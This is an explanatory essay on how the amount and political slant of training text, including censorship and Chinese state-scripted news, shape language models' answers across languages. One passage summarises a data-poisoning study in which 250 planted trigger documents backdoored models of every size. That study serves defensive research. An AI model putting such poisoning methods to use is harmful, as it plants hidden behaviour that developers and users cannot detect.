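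Yang and Roberts asked whether software trained on the two encyclopedias would pick up different associations. They studied word embeddings, an older and simpler technique than a language model. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers (here, 300), and an algorithm adjusts the lists until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely the words are associated, with 1 for arrows that point the same way. Other researchers had already run the same algorithm on both encyclopedias and published the results.

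Yang and Roberts chose groups of target words for ten categories, such as democracy, elections and surveillance. They compared these with two lists of positive and negative words. One list followed the themes of Chinese propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity on the positive side and words for chaos and decline on the negative side. The other was a general dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words. The score of a target word *t* is

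*s(t)* = (average cosine of *t* with the positive words) − (average cosine of *t* with the negative words).

For each category, they subtracted Wikipedia's average score from Baidu Baike's and divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A minus sign means Baidu Baike is less favourable.

| Category | Propaganda word list | General word list |
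|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Dissidents and activists | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Democracy scored worse in Baidu Baike on both lists, and the Communist Party scored much better. The difference for elections was smaller, and on the propaganda list it could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Freedom and collective action were closer to chaos and decline in Baidu Baike but were not more negative in general.

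The figures for dissidents point in opposite directions. Yang and Roberts suggest that censorship left too little text about these people for the algorithm to form any strong associations. Twelve of the 18 dissidents had more pages linking to them in Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, although Wikipedia is far smaller. Censorship can therefore reduce the amount of text on a subject as well as change its slant, even in a very large corpus.

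The associations also affected how programs classified news headlines. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label headlines as positive or negative, using the same 5,000 labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy hardly changed (82.8% with Baidu Baike and 81.6% with Wikipedia for the best program), but the programs rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively with Baidu Baike's embeddings than with Wikipedia's. One program gave a negative label to a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, which a human had labelled positive. The gaps were smaller in the best program, and its gap for elections was indistinguishable from zero.

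This comparison does not isolate slant, because the two sites also differ in size, editors and choice of subjects. Baidu Baike had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as the Chinese Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from these other differences, partly because censorship influences who becomes an editor and what editors know. They found a broadly similar pattern when they compared Wikipedia with the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. A newspaper and an encyclopedia have very different styles, so political control is a more likely explanation than a quirk of Baidu Baike.

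### Left and right in English

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) assembled six English corpora of about the same size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit. They removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful so that they could study the effect of respectable partisan writing. They then further trained two small existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus, a step called continued pretraining.

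The measure was the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places a respondent on a social axis and an economic axis. The social axis runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), and the economic axis runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right). For each statement, RoBERTa filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and GPT-2 wrote a reply that another program classified as agreement or disagreement.

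Training on a left- or right-leaning corpus generally moved the models in the direction of its slant. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, though most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social axis and news text by 0.64. On the economic axis, news text had the larger effect, averaging 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit text.

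Feng and colleagues also tried to produce an extremely partisan model by training RoBERTa on a larger amount of partisan text and for longer. Its scores still came nowhere near 10 or −10. This is roughly what one would expect, because pretraining fits a model to the mix of views in its corpus. More text from the same newspapers should bring the model closer to their typical opinion, but not past it.

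The slant also affected other tasks. When the team trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the versions that had been given left-leaning text were usually a point or two better at recognising attacks on Black people, and those given right-leaning text were slightly better at recognising attacks on white people. A corpus can therefore influence what a model treats as offensive, even when nobody asks it for a political opinion.

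The main weakness of this experiment is that the corpora probably differ in subject matter as well as slant. The centrist Reddit corpus came from forums that are not about politics, and left-leaning and right-leaning forums presumably discuss different things. The political compass test is also crude, and Feng and colleagues mention complaints about its vague statements, unclear scoring and Western focus. More recently, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those that models expressed on policy issues, but this correlation cannot show what would happen if a developer changed the data.

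### State-scripted news against other Chinese text

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a training experiment that matched texts by subject as well as amount. The other five studies in their *Nature* article look for Chinese state text in training data and compare commercial models' answers across languages. The article concerns state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or curates, whichever outlet prints it. In China, the central authorities send out scripted articles that both party and commercial newspapers print. In a random sample of about a million articles published by 46 newspapers between 2012 and 2022, earlier research classified 5.6% as scripted.

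The team compared scripted news with two other sets of Chinese documents: non-scripted articles from the same state-controlled press, and ordinary web pages from CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They first removed CulturaX pages that shared much wording with known state-coordinated articles. The table summarizes each model's answer to one of the test questions.

| Text added to the model | Matched to scripted news on | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
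|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | – | No, it is a democratic country |
| Non-scripted news | Topic, year and length | No, its political system is a hybrid |
| Ordinary web text | Length | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |

Waight and colleagues sorted articles into broad topics with a statistical model, then paired each scripted article with a non-scripted one of similar length from the same topic and year. This gave them 41,517 articles of each kind. They dropped 6,034 scripted articles, about an eighth of all scripted articles, because they found no match for them.

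They started from Llama 2 13B, Meta's open-weight model with 13 billion parameters. Its pretraining corpus contained very little Chinese, so it probably included almost no Chinese state-coordinated text. The team trained one copy on each document set, using 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, and saved a version after every 6,400 examples. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave every saved version and the base model the same post-training on 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English.

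Finally, the team asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the base model's answer to the same question and chose the one more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o should choose each version's answer about half the time.

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of examples also made answers more favourable, but by less. All the copies of the model started from the same weights, trained on the same number of examples in the same language, and went through the same post-training, so the amount of text cannot explain why scripted news had the largest effect. The remaining explanation is the content of the documents.

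An 80% win rate measures how consistently the answers shifted, but not how far. If every answer became only slightly more favorable to China, the win rate would be 100%. The team therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether each answer, on its own, reflected positively on China, and scripted news again had the largest effect.

Individual answers were erratic, however. Asked whether Chinese local elections are fair and just, the base model already said that they are to a certain extent. The version trained on ordinary web text praised a "multi-party system", while the one trained on non-scripted news mentioned that candidates need government approval. With 144 questions, a figure of 80% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. That margin covers the choice of questions but not any variation between repeated training runs, since the team trained only one copy on each set in the main experiment.

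### Why ordinary Chinese text had an effect too

The rise after ordinary web text changes how the 80% figure should be read. Llama 2 had learned about China almost entirely from text in other languages, mainly English. Adding Chinese web pages gave it both more Chinese text and the views common on those pages, so this result combines the effect of the amount of text with the effect of the views in it.

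Those pages might be favourable to the Chinese government for several reasons. Their writers may think better of it than people who write in English do. Some pages may repeat official ideas in words too different for the team's filter to catch. The filter also couldn't restore criticism that censors had deleted or that writers had decided not to publish. "Ordinary" Chinese web text is therefore a poor stand-in for what people would write without censorship.

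The effect of scripting is the gap between scripted news and the other sets, which is smaller than the 30 points between 80% and an even split. Non-scripted news is the closest comparison, but it could mislead in either direction. It may understate the effect of state control because the state also controls the non-scripted articles, though less tightly. It may overstate the effect of slant because the topic categories were as broad as "local politics" or "business and finance". A scripted report on a party congress could have been paired with a report on a county's road repairs. The scripted set might then contain more text about the leaders and institutions in the test questions, which would account for part of the gap. I would want to see pairs of articles about the same event before attributing the whole gap to slant.

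### Effects in other languages

The team also asked the scripted-news model the questions about China in other languages. Its answers shifted most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, less in Korean, and less still in languages such as Russian and Spanish. English answers also became somewhat more favourable. This order follows the number of tokens that each language shares with simplified Chinese, the script of the training text. Japanese, for example, uses many Chinese characters, so training on Chinese news changes how the model handles tokens that also occur in Japanese questions. Answers about countries other than China changed much less, so the model had not become more positive about everything.

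Slant can therefore cross from one language to another. A model's Japanese answers about China could reflect Chinese newspapers even if a developer had checked every Japanese document in the corpus and found nothing wrong. Cross-lingual transfer also does not always favour English, since a modest amount of Chinese text here changed answers in languages for which the team had added no text.

### From continued pretraining to a full training run

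Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model, and reached the same conclusions. Their results also changed little when they used fewer additional weights in LoRA.

The shift did become smaller for all three document sets when the team replaced the post-training instructions with Chinese translations made by GPT-4o. Commercial assistants are post-trained on far more than 6,706 examples, often in many languages, so the same text might shift their answers less.

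The timing of the slanted text is a bigger obstacle to extrapolation. In an ordinary training run, state-coordinated articles are scattered among trillions of other tokens. In the experiment they came in one block at the end of pretraining, and networks tend to overwrite what they learned earlier with what they learn later. The block was also not mixed with other text, whereas the team matched only 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX to state-coordinated media. For both reasons, the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of each document.

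But that 1.64% amounts to more than 3 million documents, far more than the experiment used, so the total effect on a commercial model could be smaller or larger than in the experiment. Waight and colleagues describe their result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

### Does the share or the number of slanted documents matter?

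Feng and colleagues and Waight and colleagues both compared whole sets of documents with different slants. Neither team mixed slanted and other text in varying proportions, so their results don't show whether doubling the size of a corpus while keeping the same number of propaganda articles would halve those articles' influence.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a training corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, as developers usually do. Into each corpus they inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents that began normally, then contained a trigger phrase, and ended in random tokens. They wanted the finished model to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained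 the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success depended mainly on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The team found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and when they planted examples in post-training data.

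Opinions probably work differently, because a trigger phrase has no competition. Suppose that *a* documents continue a certain kind of passage in the slanted way and *b* documents continue it in some other way. Pretraining pushes the model towards giving the slanted continuation a probability of

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Nobody else uses the attacker's trigger, so *b* is zero and the result is 100%, however large the rest of the corpus is. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern. But many people write about whether a government is democratic. If 250 slanted documents say that it is and 250 others say that it isn't, the slanted view's share is 50%. If the rest of the corpus then grows twentyfold, 5,000 documents disagree with the 250 slanted ones, and the share falls to about 5%.

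Opinions may also be harder to implant, because a model must apply them to questions the documents don't cover, whereas producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching trigger, and they did not test whether their triggers would survive realistic post-training.

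Still, the influence of slanted text depends on its share of the text on the same question in a similar context, and that share can be very high even when its share of the whole corpus is tiny. Few people outside a government write about a minor ministry or a new official slogan, so a few hundred articles could supply nearly everything a model learns about such a subject, which would then resemble a trigger phrase. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence where they produce a critical mass of text with consistent wording, in a language that has little training data and is spoken mainly in one country.

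Their point about languages with little training data needs a qualification. In the simple formula for cross-lingual transfer, a model weighs *n* local passages against *k* equivalent passages' worth of reliance on a dominant language. If slant changes the share of local passages that favour some view by Δ*s*, the model's estimate changes by

[*n* / (*n* + *k*)] × Δ*s*.

With *k* at 1,000, a slant that cuts support for a view from 80% to 20% of local passages would move the estimate by about 5 points if there were 100 local passages, and by about 59 points if there were 100,000. Slant therefore has less effect in a language with little text, as long as the amount of text stays fixed. But a government that publishes heavily in a small language increases both *n* and its own share of the text.

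The Llama 2 experiment suggests that the reliance on other languages can be fairly easy to overcome, at least with text added late in training. The first 6,400 scripted examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, less than 0.0002% of the roughly 2 trillion tokens in Llama 2's original pretraining.

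## Why can the two effects not be told apart from a model's answers?

Waight and colleagues could separate slant from amount because they chose the documents they added to Llama 2. Most people who study commercial models see only the answers, which they can at best compare with a survey. When a model's answer differs from the survey, the relevant training text may have been too scarce, too slanted or both, and any of these can produce the same answer.

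### Two corpora, one answer

Suppose a survey asks how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and the true average view in some country is 3. Let *n* be the amount of text on the subject in the country's language and *c* the average view in that text. Let *d* be the view that the model carries over from dominant languages such as English, and let *k* be the amount of local text at which the two sources count equally. The model's answer *y* is then

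*y* = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *d*, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*).

This is the earlier formula for cross-lingual transfer, with average views in place of percentages. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below do not describe any real model.

Let *d* be 7. The first language in the table has little text, but that text matches public opinion. The second has four times as much text, and its writers are more accepting of divorce than the public is.

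| | Scarce, faithful text | Plentiful, slanted text |
|---|---|---|
| Average view in the text (*c*) | 3 | 4.5 |
| Amount of text (*n*) | *k* | 4*k* |
| Weight of local text (*w*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Model's answer** | **5** | **5** |
| Answer after doubling the text | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Answer with unlimited text of the same kind | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer if the same amount of text were faithful | 5 | 3.8 |

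Both models answer 5, which is two points too high. Many other corpora would produce the same answer, such as one with *n* = 2*k* and *c* = 4, or one with *n* = 10*k* and *c* = 4.8. A survey can measure the error but can't show which of these corpora caused it. Asking about more subjects doesn't help much, because the text on each new subject has its own unknown average view.

The distinction matters because the two languages need different remedies. Collecting much more text of the same kind would eventually correct the first model, but the second would still be 1.5 points too high.

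Changing the amount of text would distinguish the two cases. If the text doubled and its average view stayed the same, the first model's answer would drop to about 4.3 and the second's only to about 4.8. A researcher who knows *d* can calculate *w* from the size of the drop, and then *c* from *w*. But the two answers would differ by less than half a point, so the test needs precise measurements, and models often answer survey questions inconsistently.

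The new text must also have the same average view as the old. Suppose the first language doubled its text, but the new half came from younger, urban writers whose average view was 5. The average in the text would rise to 4 and its weight to two thirds, and the model would still answer 5. An observer would wrongly conclude that the amount of text made no difference. Some of the new text on a language's web usually comes from new kinds of writers, so observing a model as that web grows is much less reliable than running an experiment.

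Even someone who knew every number in the formula could not always say how much of an error is due to scarcity. In the second language, making the text faithful first would remove 1.2 of the 2 points of error, and unlimited text would then remove the other 0.8. Providing unlimited text first would remove 0.5 points, and making that text faithful would then remove the other 1.5. Scarcity therefore accounts for 40% of the error in the first case and 25% in the second.

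The two distortions can also cancel. If the local text were strongly against divorce (*c* = 1) and *n* were 2*k*, the model would answer exactly 3. It would look accurate even though the local text would be more opposed to divorce than the public, because English-language text would shift the answer the other way. Doubling the local text would then lower the answer to 2.2 and make the model less accurate.

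### What the formula leaves out

A real model learns a spread of opinions rather than one average, and it doesn't give every passage equal weight. *k* probably differs between languages, since a language that shares many tokens with a larger one will borrow more from it. *d* isn't fixed either, because a prompt that asks for a Nigerian's view draws on what English text reports about Nigerians, which may differ a lot from what English speakers themselves think.

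The formula also assumes that each language belongs to one society. Training a model on unlimited Spanish text would not bring it to the average view in Peru, because most of that text comes from other countries. When Kazemi and colleagues removed three widely shared languages (English, Spanish and Portuguese) from their comparison, the link between website share and accuracy weakened.

Besides the amount and slant of text, post-training can shift a model's answers, whatever the corpus contains. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares five models in English, Spanish and French, and notes that training data differ between languages in volume, in how writers frame issues and in supervision after pretraining. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl and colleagues, 2026) adds the developer's home region, which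 influences the choice of training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules for its answers. Buyl and colleagues find these influences hard to separate in models whose workings are secret.

Each omission adds at least one more unknown, so separating the two effects in a real model is harder than in the formula.

### Why scarcity and slant often occur together

The same conditions often influence both the amount of text in a language and its slant, so researchers cannot assume that differences in slant will average out when they compare many languages.

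Censorship is the clearest case, because a single policy can change both the amount of text and its slant. Suppose people publish 800 articles about their government in some language, half of them critical and half favourable. If censors delete 300 of the critical articles, the total falls by more than a third, to 500, and the favourable share rises to 80%. If the government then publishes 500 favourable scripted articles, the total rises to 1,000 and the favourable share to 90%. Waight and colleagues describe both tactics, removal and flooding. Together they can leave a language with more text than it would have had under a free press, so a large corpus does not rule out political control.

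Rich countries also have more people online and more newspapers, so their languages tend to have more text from a wider range of writers. But independent newspapers increasingly charge readers or sue to keep their articles out of training data, as the *New York Times* has done. State-owned outlets have not faced the same financial pressure, and Waight and colleagues point out that they often leave their articles free to read. A crawler will therefore tend to find more journalism from a government than from its critics, even where both exist.

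Scarce text and censorship can affect the same countries. The countries with the largest errors in Kazemi and colleagues' study include Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan. Their languages in the study (Hausa, Shona, Amharic and Tajik) have the four smallest shares of websites in the sample, and three of the four countries also score below 50 out of 100 on internet freedom. Either scarcity or censorship could explain the errors, and both explanations would predict the same ranking.

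Comparing questions within a single language would avoid some of this overlap, because a country's wealth and press laws are the same for every question. Kazemi and colleagues tried something similar. They expected models to do better on questions that divide the public, because people argue about them more online. But the spread of survey answers to a question was almost unrelated to the error rate. This is only weak evidence against a quantity effect, since people can disagree about a subject without writing much about it.

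### Small corpora are easy to dominate

Where few people write in a language, one organisation can easily supply most of the text. State media supply a large share in some small languages, but the organisation need not be a government. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes the open multilingual corpus of that name, reports that websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia supply more than half of the documents in 70% of the corpus's 1,868 combinations of language and script, mostly because of the Bible sites.

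A few people can take control of a Wikipedia edition. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021) describes how a small group of administrators held power over the Croatian edition from at least 2011 until 2020. They introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and they reverted, blocked or banned editors who objected. An edition of this size has few people to resist such a group. It later had about 220,000 articles but only 13 administrators and 490 recently active users.

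Small size did not make this outcome inevitable. The Serbian Wikipedia is similar in size and age and faced similar threats, but seems to have escaped it. The Croatian edition was a more attractive target, less open about who could gain administrative powers in its early years, and more reliant on personal ties than on formal rules.

Croatian and Serbian are therefore close to a natural experiment, because their encyclopedias have similar amounts of text but different slants. But the languages are so similar that a model will use Serbian text to answer questions in Croatian and vice versa, so its answers in the two languages could differ much less than the encyclopedias do.

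### Why a huge sample can still be wrong

Survey statisticians have an exact formula for the error that comes from who ends up in a sample. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, and *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, which is large when people disagree a lot. The correlation *ρ* measures, across the whole population, how strongly a person's opinion is related to being in the sample. Random sampling keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves.

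Meng applied the formula to the 2016 American presidential election. Data from a large political survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, gave an estimated *ρ* of about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. If the electorate were evenly split and 1% of it answered, a *ρ* of that size would mean that 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else took part. This small difference would put Trump at 47.5% in the sample instead of 50%. The self-selected sample would contain about 2.3 million people, yet its error of 2.5 points would be typical of a random sample of only 400.

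Treating those 2.3 million answers as a random sample would give a margin of error of less than a tenth of a point. In Meng's words, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that even a small selection bias is extremely hard to overcome with a sample well short of 99% of the population. Any very large sample can seem safe because a sample of 99% would have almost no error even if its selection were somewhat biased.

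For a corpus, the formula can describe the gap between the average view of people who publish and the average view of the public. A slight tendency for one side to publish more can matter more than billions of extra tokens, which is a good reason to distrust sheer size. Adding text will not necessarily reduce the gap, even though the formula's middle term shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the participation rates in the election example doubled to 1.9% and 2.1%. Trump's share of the sample would still be 47.5%, because *ρ* would have increased just enough to offset the larger sample. Similarly, adding text from the same mix of writers does not change the average view in a corpus.

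The analogy has several limits. A corpus consists of tokens rather than people, and nobody knows *f* for the web. Nobody can estimate *ρ* from the corpus either, because it contains no information about the people missing from it. Meng could estimate *ρ* only because the election result was known. A language model also isn't a sample average, because it draws on other languages too. Meng's formula therefore applies at most to the difference between *c* and public opinion, and leaves out the pull towards *d*.

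### Published views and private views

Meng's formula also requires the recorded opinions to be the ones people actually hold. Under censorship, people may publish things they don't believe or keep quiet about what they do believe. Kazemi and colleagues doubt whether online text from countries with censorship can ever be a good guide to people's beliefs. If it can't, the answers of a model trained on that text may always differ from what the same people would tell an interviewer in private.

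Slant can therefore come both from who writes and from a gap between what writers believe and what they publish. In the earlier example of the language with plentiful text, the public's average view was 3 and the text's was 4.5. Suppose the people who write online privately average 3.5, and the text averages 4.5 because they are afraid to publish what they think. Half a point of the slant then comes from who writes, and one point comes from fear. A perfectly representative group of writers would remove only the half point if they were all just as afraid.

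Fear may distort the benchmark survey as well as the training text. A person who is afraid to criticise the government online may also be careful with a stranger who asks about it at the front door. If the survey in this country recorded 4 instead of the true 3, a model that answered 5 would seem to be one point off when it was really two points off.

Where there is little censorship, the gap probably comes mainly from who writes, and a broader range of writers could close much of it.

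### The case of Mandarin

Mandarin looks like a good test of whether slant matters separately from amount, since it has a lot of text and heavy political control. In an early version of their analysis, Kazemi and colleagues found that the error rate for Mandarin was higher than its 1.2% share of websites would predict. They left Mandarin out of their final results, but in an appendix they mainly blame the high error rate on China's controlled internet, where censors delete sensitive material, the state publishes propaganda, and people avoid subjects that could get them into trouble.

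This explanation is plausible, and Yang and Roberts' work on Chinese encyclopedias supports it. The direct evidence about GPT-4o is much weaker. It comes from the model's tokenizer, whose vocabulary contains character sequences that were frequent in some body of text. The journalist Zeyi Yang reported that two of the prominent Chinese entries were "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China". Kazemi and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the training data came from state-controlled media. But critics of the government and football reporters also write the country's name. The slogan is stronger evidence, but its presence in the vocabulary shows only that it was common, not what share of the text came from the state.

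According to the same reporting, much of the Chinese vocabulary consisted of phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites. If the training text was equally polluted, Mandarin had less useful text than its share of websites suggests. That would be a shortage of text about values, even without any political slant. Earlier models such as GPT-4 did not have this problem with their Chinese vocabulary. OpenAI may also have built the tokenizer from one set of documents and cleaned the data more carefully before training.

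Much Chinese conversation takes place on WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share their data with other developers. The missing data reduces the amount of Chinese text available and also changes its slant, because state media, spam and the foreign platforms that some Chinese speakers can reach make up more of what is left.

Other explanations have nothing to do with training data. The Chinese version of the World Values Survey lacked about 20 questions, including some on elections, civil war and neighbourhood security. A missing question cannot count as an error, but leaving out political subjects makes Mandarin's error rate harder to compare with those of other languages. The Chinese wording of other questions omitted a phrase, but this probably mattered less because the model read the same wording as the Chinese respondents.

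The scoring method is a more serious concern, because the Mandarin result comes from a rule that Kazemi and colleagues later abandoned. That rule counted a gap of three points on a common 1–10 scale as an error. Neighbouring answers are three points apart on a question with four possible answers, so a model makes an error there if it is one step off, whereas on a question with ten possible answers it has to be three steps off. The Mandarin score could be poor because the mistakes happened to fall on questions with few possible answers. Kazemi and colleagues give no Mandarin result under their final scoring rule, so nobody can check whether Mandarin would still stand out.

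The most useful comparison is with Indonesian, which also has 1.2% of websites. It tied with Mandarin for the highest error rate among the high-resource languages, although Indonesia has no censorship system comparable to China's. A language can therefore have an error rate that high without Chinese-style control of the media. The two languages could still have reached that rate for different reasons, as the two imaginary languages did when they both reached 5.

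How unusual Mandarin looks also depends on how we count its text. It would be an even bigger outlier if we counted pages in Common Crawl, where Chinese has about as many as Japanese.

Political control remained in the study even without Mandarin, because the sample included Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese, and the governments of Russia, Iran and Vietnam all restrict the press. Native speakers checked a questionnaire in traditional Chinese from Taiwan, but Taiwan is not among the final 21 cases. Comparing Taiwan with mainland China would have kept the language roughly constant while varying the degree of censorship, although mainland text would still have influenced the model's answers in traditional Chinese.

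### Distance from the line is not a measure of slant

Each language's distance from the regression line includes everything that website share does not predict, such as post-training, scoring quirks, chance and how far a country's values are from those in English text. We therefore can't treat the line as the effect of amount and the distance as the effect of slant. Kazemi and colleagues come close to doing this when they link Mandarin's unusually high error rate to the bias in Chinese text.

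Under the formula, such differences can be large without any slant. Suppose two languages have equally scarce and faithful text, so that *n* = *k* in both, and let *d* again be 7. If the public's average view is 3 in one country and 6 in the other, the model answers 5 and 6.5, with errors of 2 points and half a point. A line based only on the amount of text predicts the same error for both, so one language lies above the line and the other below it, though neither has slanted text.

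The regression can also hide the effect of slant. If small languages tend to have more slanted text, the regression will count the resulting errors as an effect of having few websites (omitted-variable bias). If slant added the same amount to every language's error rate, the whole line would move up and no language would stand out. And if slant and the pull from English cancel out, a language with badly slanted text could lie below the line and look unusually well represented.

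To interpret their results as an effect of the amount of text, Kazemi and colleagues had to assume that the text in each language is balanced, for example that it represents left-leaning and right-leaning views equally. They say this is unlikely to be fully true. Young people write more on social media and lean further left, poorer people have less access to the internet, and automated moderation wrongly removes more posts from minorities and from people with unpopular political views. Their study did not examine how far these biases differ between languages. They acknowledge that some of the errors they found may come from slanted text instead of a shortage of text, and that they could not easily tell which.

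Assuming that the text is balanced would also be wrong here, because the survey measures public opinion, which is often not evenly divided. In the imaginary country where the average view of divorce is 3, a corpus that gave both sides equal space might average 5.5, the middle of the scale. Unlimited text of that kind would leave the model 2.5 points too high. Anyone who attributes the remaining errors to scarcity must assume that the text matches public opinion on every question in every language. Researchers can test that assumption only by examining the text itself.

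## Do different answers in different languages reveal the training data?

Companies rarely let outsiders read the text used to train their commercial models, so researchers look for evidence of it in the models' answers. In a language audit, they ask one model the same questions in several languages and compare the answers. If the model draws mainly on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, a difference between its Chinese and English answers should reflect a difference between the Chinese and English training text.

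The earlier formula for mixing local and dominant text shows what such a difference would measure. If a model answers *d* in English and *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *d* in another language, where *c* is the average view in the local text and *w* its weight, subtracting the English answer leaves

gap = *w* × (*c* − *d*).

Comparing a model's answers in two languages cancels out anything that shifts both by the same amount, which is an advantage over comparing a single answer with a survey. But the gap between the answers still depends on both the amount of local text and its slant. A gap of zero could mean that the two bodies of text agree, or that the model hardly uses the local one.

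On some subjects, models use local text very little. Waight and colleagues asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, without naming a country. Most answers matched the American schedule. Even for doses with a different local schedule, the models gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time. GPT-4o gave the local age about 17% of the time for countries that are home to 98% of a language's speakers, and 8% of the time for countries with 60%. The language of the prompt made some difference, but much less than an audit assumes.

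### Chinese and English answers about China

Questions about politics gave clearer results. In November 2023, following a preregistered plan, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about China's leaders, institutions and political system in both Chinese and English. They translated every answer into the other language so that nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. The assistants then picked the answer in each pair that was more favorable to its subject.

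On 70 questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the raters picked the answer to the Chinese prompt. On 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from guessing. If GPT-3.5 were simply warmer in Chinese, or if translation made its Chinese answers sound better, the raters should have preferred those answers on the other subjects too.

The team repeated the test on more models, with a language model as the judge. The judge rated the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the larger model from each company differed more between languages. Correcting the judge's errors with a sample of human ratings hardly changed the results. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This fits the idea that the answers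 come from Chinese text, because Chinese state media often defends other authoritarian governments.

To see whether ordinary users would see the same difference, the team tested the models on 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics. Nearly half of those asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a work document, so the slant may reach people who never asked for an opinion.

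One of the article's referees found the result unsurprising, since models reflect their training data. The team replied that the difference could easily have disappeared, because a model processes all languages with largely the same parameters and post-training alters them for every language at once. This is a fair defence of the audit, but comparing answers can't separate the influence of scripted news from that of ordinary Chinese web text, which also made answers more favourable to China in the team's Llama 2 experiment.

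Some of the difference may also have little to do with China. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had four models write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, half about China and half about the United States. Another model classified each text on a scale from wholly positive to wholly negative. The table gives the percentage of wholly positive texts.

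| Model | China issues, English prompt | China issues, Chinese prompt | US issues, English prompt | US issues, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.0 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 | 30.2 | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3 | 29.5 | 4.1 | 9.2 |

Chinese prompts raised the share of wholly positive texts on both China issues and US issues. For GPT-4o-mini, the share rose by 16.1 percentage points on China issues and 8.3 on US issues, so roughly half of the rise on China issues could be a general effect of writing in Chinese. For Qwen-3, the rises were 23.2 and 5.1 points, so a general effect could explain only about a fifth of the rise on China issues, and the rest would be specific to China.

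This subtraction is only a rough guide, because several of the "US" issues also concern China, including the role of giant pandas in diplomacy. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 also wrote more negative texts about US issues in Chinese, with the share that was mostly or wholly negative rising from about 19% to 30% for both models. Part of the difference between languages therefore seems to be how readily a model takes a side.

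### Press freedom in 37 countries

China is a single case, so Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other countries. They chose 37 countries that each contain at least 70% of their national language's speakers, reasoning that one government's media policy would then affect most of the text. They left out languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. For each country, they put about 134 questions on the country, its institutions and its leaders to four models, in the national language and in English, and had a model judge which answer was more favourable.

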